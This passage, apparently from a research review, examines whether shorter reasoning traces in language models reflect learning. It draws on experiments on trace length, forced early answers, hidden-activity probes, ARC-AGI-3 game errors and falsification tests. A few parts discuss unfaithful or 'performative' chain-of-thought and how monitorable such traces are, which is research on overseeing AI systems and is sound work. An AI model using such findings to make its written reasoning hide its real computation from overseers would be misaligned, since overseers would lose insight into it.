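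However, the prompts that contained the cards also included instructions to be brief. Doubao's prompt set a token budget, and GPT-OSS-120B's limited each reasoning step to five words. In a separate test on 1,000 mathematics problems, Doubao Seed 2.0 averaged 2,240 tokens both without a card and with one chosen by keyword search. Much of the apparent saving in the main mathematics test may therefore have come from the brevity instructions.

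The programming results are better evidence because the prompts contained only the cards and the problem. Gemini used 15.5% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed. GPT-OSS-120B used 1.9% more tokens, but its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.3%. Stored methods can evidently shorten some models' traces, but they can also help a model solve more problems without shortening its traces.

The benefit was less consistent when the cards came from a different source. Zhao and colleagues made a second library from 7,616 contest problems and tested it on 120 questions from other mathematics contests. Four of the five models wrote between 4.9% and 17.5% less, while Gemini wrote 8.6% more. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for two, always by less than two percentage points. These small changes suggest that some methods carry over to other contests, but the models didn't discover those methods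 by practicing on the test questions. A shorter trace may show that the prompt supplied useful knowledge, as with the strategies that researchers put into o1-mini's prompt.

### Narrow or general learning

In CogARC (2026), a study of abstract reasoning puzzles, participants became faster over as many as 75 problems, but the researchers found no evidence that they had become better at working out the rules. The participants may have become more familiar with the format or more willing to answer quickly. Similarly, if reasoning models wrote shorter traces over a similar series of puzzles, that alone wouldn't show that they had become better at working out the rules.

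A drop in trace length is good evidence of learning only if the model stays accurate on new problems of the same kind and neither its reward nor its prompt encourages brevity. Otherwise the model may have memorised answers, started to skip reasoning it needs, or just followed an instruction. None of the studies of shrinking traces clearly meets all these conditions. Singh and colleagues come closest, since they rewarded only correct answers, but they don't show that their test problems were new or rule out the length bias.

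When traces got shorter with learning, the learning was probably narrow. Singh and colleagues' models got worse at other tasks, and the shortening that Pan and Zhao measured was most reliable when questions were nearly identical. R1-Zero improved most broadly, getting better at mathematics, programming and science while its traces grew longer. A model that learns to solve harder problems may need to write more, so looking only for shorter traces would have missed the clearest case of general learning.

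## Altering the trace and reading the model's hidden activity

R1-Zero's traces grew as its answers improved, but that alone doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the improvement. Researchers can test this by changing a trace and checking whether the answer changes. They can also measure the model's hidden activity while it writes. If trace length is a poor measure of the computation behind an answer, a shrinking trace needn't mean that the model has less left to work out.

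### The same plan at two lengths

Longer traces are often less accurate than shorter ones, but a model also writes more when an attempt is going badly. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of a failing attempt. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired each short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan, as judged by a language model.

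Among reasoning models from developers other than DeepSeek, the longer trace was about as accurate as the shorter one on competition mathematics (0.5 percentage points lower). In one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all traces, but about zero when the plan was held constant. Greater length did raise accuracy by 1.9 points in the small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and by as much as 7.9 points on school mathematics in some models without reasoning training.

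Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the extra text in each longer trace did, without telling it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace in a pair was right than when the shorter one was. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, even among the models for which length made no difference on average.

The experiment pairs only traces that follow the same plan, which leaves out the cases where length might matter most. A trace that abandons a failing plan and tries another wouldn't be paired with one that stops early. The experiment therefore shows that wordiness hardly matters, but it provides little evidence about exploration.

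In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave four models concise and verbose rewrites of the same reasoning, with the numbers masked so that the models couldn't copy the answer. The verbose versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a related test, they padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding barely changed accuracy, but meaningful traces of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. However, rewritten traces are unnatural inputs. In a pilot test, the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites failed a check for whether the model would have written that token.

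The padding result can be reconciled with the maze experiments, where traces from the wrong maze helped a small transformer find correct paths. That transformer had been trained on mismatched traces, while these models had not been trained to use padding. Tokens without relevant content can evidently help a model that has learned to use them.

### The shortest sufficient trace

If much of a trace is unnecessary, it may be better to measure only the part that the model needs. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define a problem's difficulty for a model as the shortest opening part of its trace from which it can give the right answer. They split each trace into steps at line breaks, cut it after each step, and add a sentence that makes the model answer at once. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the forced answer after $i$ steps and $y$ is the right answer, the difficulty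 is

$$\tau = \min\{\, i : \hat{y}_i = y \,\}$$

A difficulty of zero means that the model can answer without any trace.

Suppose a model writes a 20-step trace, and its forced answers are wrong through step 5 and right at step 6. The problem's difficulty is 6, and the model wrote the other 14 steps, 70% of the trace, after it could already answer correctly. Caldarella and colleagues call this verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, and harmful overthinking if the model has changed to a wrong answer. A problem with a 12-step trace whose forced answer is first right at step 11 would count as harder, even though its trace is shorter.

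A trace can be much longer than the model needs to reach the right answer. Qwen3 averaged 372.5 steps on AIME 2025. Stopping at the first right answer would have cut that average to 29.9 and raised accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%. The models in the study needed no trace for many questions about pictures.

These figures probably exaggerate how early a model has solved a problem, because the researchers use the answer key to choose the stopping point. If a model guessed independently among four options at eight points, the chance of at least one right answer would be $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%. Caldarella and colleagues point out, however, that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which is the opposite of what guessing would produce. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999.

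But a model can mention the right answer as one of several candidates before its reasoning supports that answer over the others. In the 20-step example, the forced answer might be right at step 6, wrong at step 9, and right from step 15 onwards. Step 15 would then be a better estimate than step 6 of when the model reached a stable answer.

A stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key gives a more modest result. When the researchers ended each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The later half of the text therefore added about two percentage points of accuracy. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the accuracy of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models rises along the trace.

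This measure could make the game experiments more informative. A model that has learned the rules should need fewer steps before it can name its move, so learning should shorten the sufficient part of the trace. If only the rest gets shorter, the model may just be checking less.

### Shorter traces on unchanged problems

Rodionov and colleagues compared the reasoning text before and after the first candidate answer and found that irrelevant context mostly shortens the part after it. Their results offer the most direct alternative to learning as an explanation for shrinking traces, because the problems stayed the same. The table shows how much the average number of reasoning tokens changed when a long extract from Shakespeare came before the problem, or when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation.

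| Model | Olympiad mathematics, after Shakespeare | Olympiad mathematics, after another problem | Science questions, after Shakespeare | Science questions, after another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43% | −40% | −44% | −62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −32% | −19% | −44% | −63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −51% | −18% | −66% | −58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −14% | −6% | −16% | −74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −21% | +3% | −31% | −58% |

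The drop in accuracy varied just as widely. On the science questions, Gemini's accuracy barely fell, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare extract. In a more detailed test on olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

On easier competition problems, inserting a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer insertions shortened them by about half. In the ZELDA run, DeepSeek V3.2's first trace alone added perhaps 3,000 tokens to the transcript. If V3.2 responds to context as Qwen does, its traces could have shrunk noticeably by the second move even if it had learned nothing. But its transcript was relevant to the game, so the effect may have been smaller or larger than with the Shakespeare text.

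Added context also makes a model more confident in the same work. Rodionov and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B nearly finished traces and asked how confident it was in them. It gave its highest confidence score to 62% of the traces when the problem stood alone and to 90% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first. Because irrelevant text can produce both a short trace and high stated confidence, the two together don't show that a model has mastered a problem.

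The missing checks lowered Gemma's accuracy on olympiad problems. When the researchers took the traces written after the Shakespeare extract and added a request to check everything again, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the extract, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored without any irrelevant text.

Restoring the length of the trace didn't fully restore accuracy, however. After extra training on problems with irrelevant context, a small Olmo model wrote almost as much with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the problem as without them, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

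### Answers without a trace

A model may also write little because it can do the work in its hidden activity. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, could do when they had to answer without writing a trace. The tests were 43 sets of questions on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas.

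The paper estimates the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first is the time a person would need, taken from human trials where possible and otherwise estimated by Claude Opus 4.7. The second is the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in any correct solution across eight attempts. Taking the minimum removes some of the wordiness from the count, much as using the shortest sufficient trace does.

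For each model, they then fitted a curve to its accuracy without a trace. With $x$ for the token count and $h$ for the count at which the model gets half the questions right, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (x/h)^b}$$

where $b$ sets how quickly accuracy falls. For GPT-5.5, $h$ was about 1,500 tokens. If $b$ were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, GPT-5.5 would answer 91% of questions correctly when o3-mini needed 150 tokens, and 9% when it needed 15,000. In human time, GPT-5.5's halfway point was about three minutes.

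This link supports a limited use of trace length, since the smallest number of tokens one model needs for a question helps predict whether another model can answer it without a trace. But the 1,500 figure describes o3-mini's writing, not GPT-5.5's hidden computation. Some questions also test recall, so a model might answer them from memory. On the other hand, reasoning models aren't usually forced to answer at once, and Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound.

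Many individual moves in the grid games would take a person only a few seconds. Once V3.2 had its own position, (12,4), and its target's position, (17,4), it could probably have chosen to move right without writing anything. The short trace at that step may therefore describe a choice that didn't depend on the trace.

The human-time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, although the 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days. A short trace from a newer model is therefore weaker evidence that the model did little work.

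A model's design can also change how much computation goes into each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass their activity through the same layers several times before writing a token. Doubling the passes from four to eight left the amount of text about the same on most tasks, so traces of equal length can involve different amounts of computation. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for developers to report how much step-by-step computation a model's design allows between pieces of readable text.

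### Removing, rewording and replacing the trace

Researchers can test whether a particular answer depends on its trace by altering the trace and measuring how likely the model still is to give that answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses three such tests.

| Change | The answer becomes much less likely | The answer stays about as likely |
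|---|---|---|
| Remove the trace | The model needed a trace | The model could answer without one |
| Reword it, keeping its meaning and length | The exact wording mattered | The ordinary meaning was probably enough |
| Replace it with an equally long trace from another task | The content mattered | The model needed only the extra tokens, or no trace at all |

They score the first test, which they call necessity, by comparing the answer's probability with the original trace, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and with no trace, $p_{\text{none}}$:

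$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}})}$$

A score near 0 means removing the trace made little difference, and a score near 1 means it made a large one. The score is 0.91 if the answer's probability falls from 90% to 10%, but it is still 0.83 if the probability falls from 99% to 90%, even though the model remains very likely to give the same answer. The score is therefore hard to interpret for confident answers without the probabilities beside it.

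Replacing the trace is the most useful of these tests for judging length. If a model fails with no trace but succeeds with an irrelevant one of the same length as the original, the tokens are giving it room to compute. Their number might then measure computation even though their content explains nothing. If the model succeeds with no trace, its usual trace length is weak evidence of how much it needed to write.

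The removal test can show that a model didn't need its trace, but not that the model ignored it. A person who can do a sum in their head may still use paper when they have it, and a model may likewise have two ways to reach an answer. Liu and colleagues also warn that altered traces may confuse some models simply because those models never saw such inputs in training. Even a trace that passes all three tests may not be fully faithful, since it could still leave out part of the reasoning.

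Resampling produces more natural text because the model writes the replacement. A researcher can cut a trace before a particular sentence, let the model continue many times, and see whether continuations without that sentence lead to different answers. If they do, the sentence probably influenced the result. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes resampling as an effective way to study causes, but notes that it can require too much compute for very large models or long traces.

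Rodionov and colleagues used resampling to test how added context changes the ending of a nearly finished trace. The word "but" appeared in 46% of the new endings with no added context and in 20% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens added. The context must have caused this difference, since the reasoning so far was identical. The test explains why the model stopped checking, but it doesn't show whether the trace was faithful.

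### Paths through hidden activity

A longer trace could mean that the model is repeating the same kind of computation more times, or that it is computing differently. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, used hidden activity to try to distinguish the two. They treat one layer's activity at each token as a point in space, so the points form a path as the model writes.

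They measure how direct the path is by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by the total distance travelled. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activity at sampled point $t$, directness is

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_T - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A straight path scores 1, and a path that returns to its starting point scores 0.

Longer paths tend to have lower directness for reasons unrelated to reasoning. If a point moves one unit at a time in random directions, its distance from the start typically grows with the square root of the number of moves. After 100 moves it is about 10 units away, so its directness is about 0.10. After 400 moves it is about 20 units away, and its directness is about 0.05. Harder problems produce longer traces, so their paths would look less direct even if the model processed every problem in the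 same way.

Gjølbye and colleagues correct for this with a regression. For each model and layer, they fit a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of trace length, then subtract the predicted value from the actual one. Suppose the line predicts 0.10 for an easy problem with 1,000 tokens and 0.05 for a hard one with 4,000. If the actual values are 0.09 and 0.06, the corrected values are −0.01 and +0.01. The hard problem has the less direct path in the raw data, but it scores higher after the correction because its path is more direct than its length would suggest.

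The researchers compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, on 500 problems in each of three areas. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. In competitive programming, the correction changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. The corrected median for the comparison models was −0.04. Unlike the comparison models, the reasoning models therefore took relatively direct paths on hard programming problems.

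The difference was smaller in mathematics, where the corrected correlations were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for the others. In logic problems about whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, the correlations were +0.26 and +0.24, so the pattern had little to do with reasoning training.

The programming result is evidence that these reasoning models don't just run the same process for longer on harder problems. It held for both correct and incorrect answers and was already visible in the first tenth of the trace. But its size depended on how the researchers corrected for length. Five of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' traces, so the result may apply less well to models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

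A direct path isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning. In most of the reasoning models, the programming pattern occurred alongside changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty in the text, which might sound like wandering. When the researchers altered hidden activity along the direction that encoded difficulty, the paths didn't change correspondingly, so they don't know what causes the pattern.

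### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* measures effort within each token. A model converts its last layer's output into probabilities for the next token, and researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see what each would have predicted. They compare each layer's prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A token counts as settled at the first layer where this difference falls to 0.5 or below.

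A deep-thinking token is one whose prediction settles only in about the last 15% of the model's layers. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. If 200 of the 1,000 tokens in a trace settle this late, the trace's deep-thinking ratio is 0.20. Common words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the results of calculations tend to settle later.

Across 32 combinations of models, settings and tests, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with −0.594 for the number of tokens. These figures come from sorting the answers into five groups and comparing the groups' averages, which makes a relationship look much tighter than it is for individual answers. They also don't establish that the ratio measures effort. Hard problems should require more effort and produce more errors, so a good measure of effort might well correlate negatively with accuracy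 across problems.

Comparing answers to the same question avoids this difficulty. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B answer each AIME 2025 question 48 times and took majority votes. Voting among all the answers gave 92.7% accuracy. Voting among only the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios gave 94.7%, compared with 87.3% for the shortest half and 86.7% for the longest half. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the gain from 92.7% to 94.7% is less than one question. The near tie between short and long answers agrees with Wang and Reid's finding that length matters little when the problem and the plan stay the same.

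The ratio might help identify copying in the game traces. In an example from the paper, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers after the model had written it once. If short game traces mostly repeat earlier conclusions, they should contain fewer deep-thinking tokens than traces of similar length in which the model works out something new. But we couldn't tell from a low ratio whether the model had remembered a route or a rule.

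### Reading the answer before the trace states it

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's hidden activity. They train a probe, a small program that takes this activity as input, to predict the model's final answer. Boppana and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the trace, they compared the probe with two other methods. One was to cut the trace short and make the model answer. The other was to have a second language model read the text so far and identify the answer reached, if any.

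On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

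When the researchers used the probe's confidence to decide when to stop the model's reasoning, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on easier questions and 30% on harder ones, with similar accuracy. Most of the length on easy questions therefore came after the answer was available. Larger models also tended to have a readable answer earlier, so the same trace length can mean different things in a large model and a small one.

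Boppana and colleagues call the extra text performative because the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident. That label may not fit some traces, since checking a good guess is sensible. They also found that changes of mind, such as backtracking, appeared mostly in traces where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so at least some of the apparent hesitation reflects real uncertainty. However, the changes of mind didn't reliably coincide with the shifts.

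A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a model about to write a candidate's name must already hold that name in its activity, even if it will later reject the candidate. The paper tests this on puzzles where the model discusses several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. At the same points, a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

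The probe could decode the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. If the researchers had tested the probe only at that last point, they might have mistaken a signal of the next word for a settled decision.

This doesn't overturn the results on easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, a probe that could use the whole trace so far read the final answer much better than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so we can't tell which difference mattered. One plausible explanation is that the puzzles required reasoning, while a model can often recall the answer to a factual question at once. This fits the puzzle results, where Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% with a written explanation but a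 probe found no sign of the answer beforehand.

Being able to read an answer from hidden activity also doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests this by copying activity from a run with a trace into a run where the model has to answer directly. On average, 17% of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it. Some states therefore carry information that the model can use without the text, but most weren't enough on their own.

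Probes would be hard to use on the short traces in games. In a two-sentence trace, the model names its next move almost immediately, so a probe might detect only the word the model is about to write. A simpler test would be to copy the game at each step, make the model choose a move without a trace, and compare that move with the one it chooses after reasoning. If the two moves matched more often as the traces shrank, the model would need its written reasoning less. It could still be following a remembered route, so the test would also need levels where that route no longer works.

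## What traces say about the rules of a domain

Trace length and hidden activity give only indirect evidence of what a model takes the rules of a game to be. The model may state its version of the rules outright in the trace, so a researcher can compare it with the real rules. But the researcher has to decide what counts as a hypothesis or a test, and find out whether the model acts on what it writes.

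### Coding a trace

To code a trace, researchers cut it into steps and label each step by what it does. Five labels would cover most of a game trace. A hypothesis proposes a rule, such as "gold objects are enemies". A test is a move chosen because its result could count against the rule. A revision changes the rule after a surprise, a plan sets out a series of moves, and execution carries them out. Botos and colleagues describe eight reasoning modes that overlap with these labels, but their case study doesn't count how often each mode occurs.

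In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the types of reasoning step in traces from mathematics problems, mostly produced by DeepSeek-R1. Their 17 categories include hypothesis generation, strategic planning, deduction, self-monitoring (checking the work so far), causal attribution (explaining why an attempt failed) and branch changing (dropping one approach for another). They treated each paragraph as a step, and 82% of steps received exactly one label. They labelled 9,841 steps from 30 traces themselves, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 268,000 more, with a prompt tuned to match the human labels.

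Agreement between Gemini and the human labels was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 when all the steps were pooled, but 0.59 when every category counted equally, because Gemini did worse on rare categories such as causal attribution. This weakness matters for studying how models learn rules, since a model that explains why it died is learning something about the game. Both figures may be too high, because the human annotators started from labels that the automated system had proposed and corrected them, which probably brought the two sets closer together.

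A label also describes the form of a step rather than what it achieves. DeepSeek-R1 often checks its work after reaching an answer, but Chen and colleagues found that this corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut each trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the answers. Because they used the prompt only on wrong answers, the experiment doesn't show how many right answers it would have made wrong. It does show that a trace can contain many checks and still lack one that could find the mistake.

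### Counts and shares

Raw counts of hypotheses are misleading because longer traces tend to contain more steps of every kind. In Chen and colleagues' data on programming contests, traces averaged 607 steps when the answer was wrong and 351 when it was right. If hypotheses made up 5% of the steps in both groups, traces with wrong answers would contain about 30 each and traces with right answers about 18, solely because of length. Difficulty also confounds the comparison, because a hard problem may both require more hypotheses and lead to a longer trace.

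Hypotheses made up a larger share of the steps in wrong mathematics traces than in right ones, by about four percentage points according to Gemini's labels. There were too few human labels to confirm this, and their interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points more in wrong traces to 1.8 points less. Hypotheses also came later in wrong traces, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in right ones. This may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model has to guess again when its first approach fails. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, showed no difference in timing.

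The share of a trace made up of hypotheses can also mislead. If a model adds 50 paragraphs of arithmetic to a trace with ten hypotheses, that share falls even though the number of hypotheses stays the same. Researchers can more safely compare traces of similar length, or correct the count for length as Gjølbye and colleagues did for paths through hidden activity. In a game, they could also count hypotheses per new object or unexpected event. A fall in that number would be harder to explain by shorter traces alone.

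### Drawings in text characters

A trace can contain all the right kinds of steps without describing one coherent domain. Marjanović and colleagues ran an early test of this by having DeepSeek-R1 draw objects and simulate physical scenes using ordinary text characters. In a drawing, the model has to put the parts in the right places as well as describe them correctly.

R1 could identify the important parts, but it failed to combine them properly or to improve a draft step by step. It also relied heavily on symbols and mathematics, even for fairly intuitive tasks. That reliance isn't necessarily a fault, since equations can model a falling ball very well. The failure to improve drafts is stronger evidence of a problem, because a model with a stable picture of the object should be able to compare a draft with that picture and correct the differences.

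However, text drawings are a harsh test. To line up two parts of a drawing, a language model has to track columns it can't see. A bad drawing could therefore come from a model that represents the object well but can't lay it out in text.

### Winning a level without learning its rule

Games offer a fairer test, because the program handles the drawing and the model only has to choose moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 handmade games, each designed to be unlike anything the player has seen. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. In May 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (which had scored 0.43%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The foundation reports that it wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with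 it, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis describes three common errors but doesn't give the number of runs that contained each.

The most common error was identifying a real effect without working out its role in the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never combined these facts into the strategy of turning the container and then dipping it to reproduce a target picture, and it scored 0%. This resembles R1's failure to combine the parts of a drawing, but poor layout can't explain this one.

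The second error was mistaking the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes a trace in which the model guesses that the game could be more like Breakout and that the central object might be the ball. Tentative guesses are a normal part of exploring, but this one became an error because, according to ARC Prize, the model based its actions on such analogies.

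The third error matters most for judging what a model has learned. In ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. The game required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the first level was simple enough to win despite the false belief. On the second level, the model turned this belief into the rule "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

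The model won the first level even though its theory of the game was false. The win alone would have suggested that the model understood the game, and the model apparently treated its theory as correct. Botos and colleagues may be right that DeepSeek V3.2 carried a theory from level to level in BAIT, but a model can also carry over a false theory, and it may write just as little when it relies on a false theory as when it relies on a correct one.

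A model can find a correct rule and then fail to use it. In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and won the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. A researcher who searched the trace for the correct rule would have found it and might have given the model too much credit.

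ARC Prize also concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including right ones, but didn't commit to any. This contrast is less certain because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test. Its text came from a separate mode designed to make it describe how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. Having to keep describing its interpretations may well have led it to produce more of them.

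### Lost notes and later scores

GPT-5.5 may also have kept reopening old questions because it couldn't see its earlier answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines runs by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness, the program that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it lost the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

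OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model wrote less reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The long traces under the official harness were therefore partly a result of losing earlier reasoning. This directly supports the idea that a model writes less when it can reread its earlier reasoning, although the threefold gain in score came from changing two settings at once.

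Scores have since risen so far that the three errors can't be general limits of reasoning models. The table gives results for selected models from ARC Prize's analysis and the list in its *Results*.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
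| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a high score requires efficient play as well as wins. Some recent models score low, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (5.81% in October) and Meta's Muse Spark Open (0.42%).

The harness still affects the best models' scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its private reasoning. Some of the gap between the May and September scores therefore comes from the test conditions, but even 62.7% is far above any score from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

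### Tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong

Opus 4.7's win in ka59 fitted both its false theory and the true rule, so the win couldn't show which was right. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1960 with Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. The experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, and participants propose other triples to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers increasing by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the rule is any increasing sequence, so participants who only try triples that match their guess never discover that it is too narrow.

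*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a version with categories of things instead of numbers. The model sees three items, such as two mammals and a bird, and has up to 20 turns to find a target category that includes all three. On each turn it either guesses the category or proposes three new items and states the hypothesis it is testing. The starting items always come from a narrower category than the target. If the target is "animal", they might all be vertebrates.

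When a model's hypothesis is too narrow, everything that fits the hypothesis also fits the real rule. Suppose a model suspects that the rule is "vertebrate". If it proposes a trout, a frog and a sparrow, they will fit whether the rule is "vertebrate" or "animal". If it proposes an ant, a snail and a crab, they will fit "animal" but not "vertebrate", so the answer will show which of the two rules is wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the first kind of test positive and the second negative.

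Across 12 models, those that relied more on positive tests won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75% of 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. For models without reasoning training, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive, and the best of them won 41% of its games. The small reasoning models GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B won only 12% and 21%, so reasoning training wasn't enough by itself for a model to win often.

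The link between negative tests and winning is partly due to the game's design, because a model that starts with too narrow a hypothesis can hardly win without testing items that don't fit it. Bertolazzi and colleagues accept that positive tests can be the better choice elsewhere. If the hypothesis is too broad, for instance, items that fit it may turn out not to fit the rule. Researchers should therefore check whether the model chose a test whose result would differ if its hypothesis were wrong, rather than simply count the negative tests in a trace. This requires knowing the real rules, which designers of artificial games always know.

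### When an incomplete belief ends exploration

A model that stops testing the rules too early can settle into a routine that looks like mastery. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had models play 20 new text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Models play each game several times and can use what they learned in earlier attempts, but their weights don't change.

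In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. In one run, Claude Opus 5 failed to fuse two gems, concluded "never combine tier-3 gems", and treated its list of recipes as complete. From then on it repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score is 791. Its traces would probably have become short and regular, because it had stopped looking for new recipes. Trace length alone would not have distinguished this run from one in which the model had learned every recipe.

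Another GemForge run used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the model's prompt between attempts. The model had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. A later prompt banned fusing any gems of the second or third tier. The rule excluded many combinations the model had never tried, including one that works. The scores over five attempts were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

Opus 5 had a different problem in Haunted Inn, where the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. In its first attempt, it knew some of the taboos but played badly because it didn't plan ahead. It correctly recorded that actors and scholars must not be neighbours and that guests with lanterns couldn't use the mirror room, but it gave each guest the first room that seemed safe and had none left for the last actor. In the next attempt, it decided to keep some rooms in reserve, and its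 score rose from 100 to 115. The guests had also changed, so the new plan may not have caused the rise.

Li and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are. They couldn't see the models' private reasoning, so they drew the cases from actions, visible comments and saved notes. Opus 5 may have considered other fusions in its private reasoning and rejected them for reasons it never wrote down.

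### Acting against a stated belief

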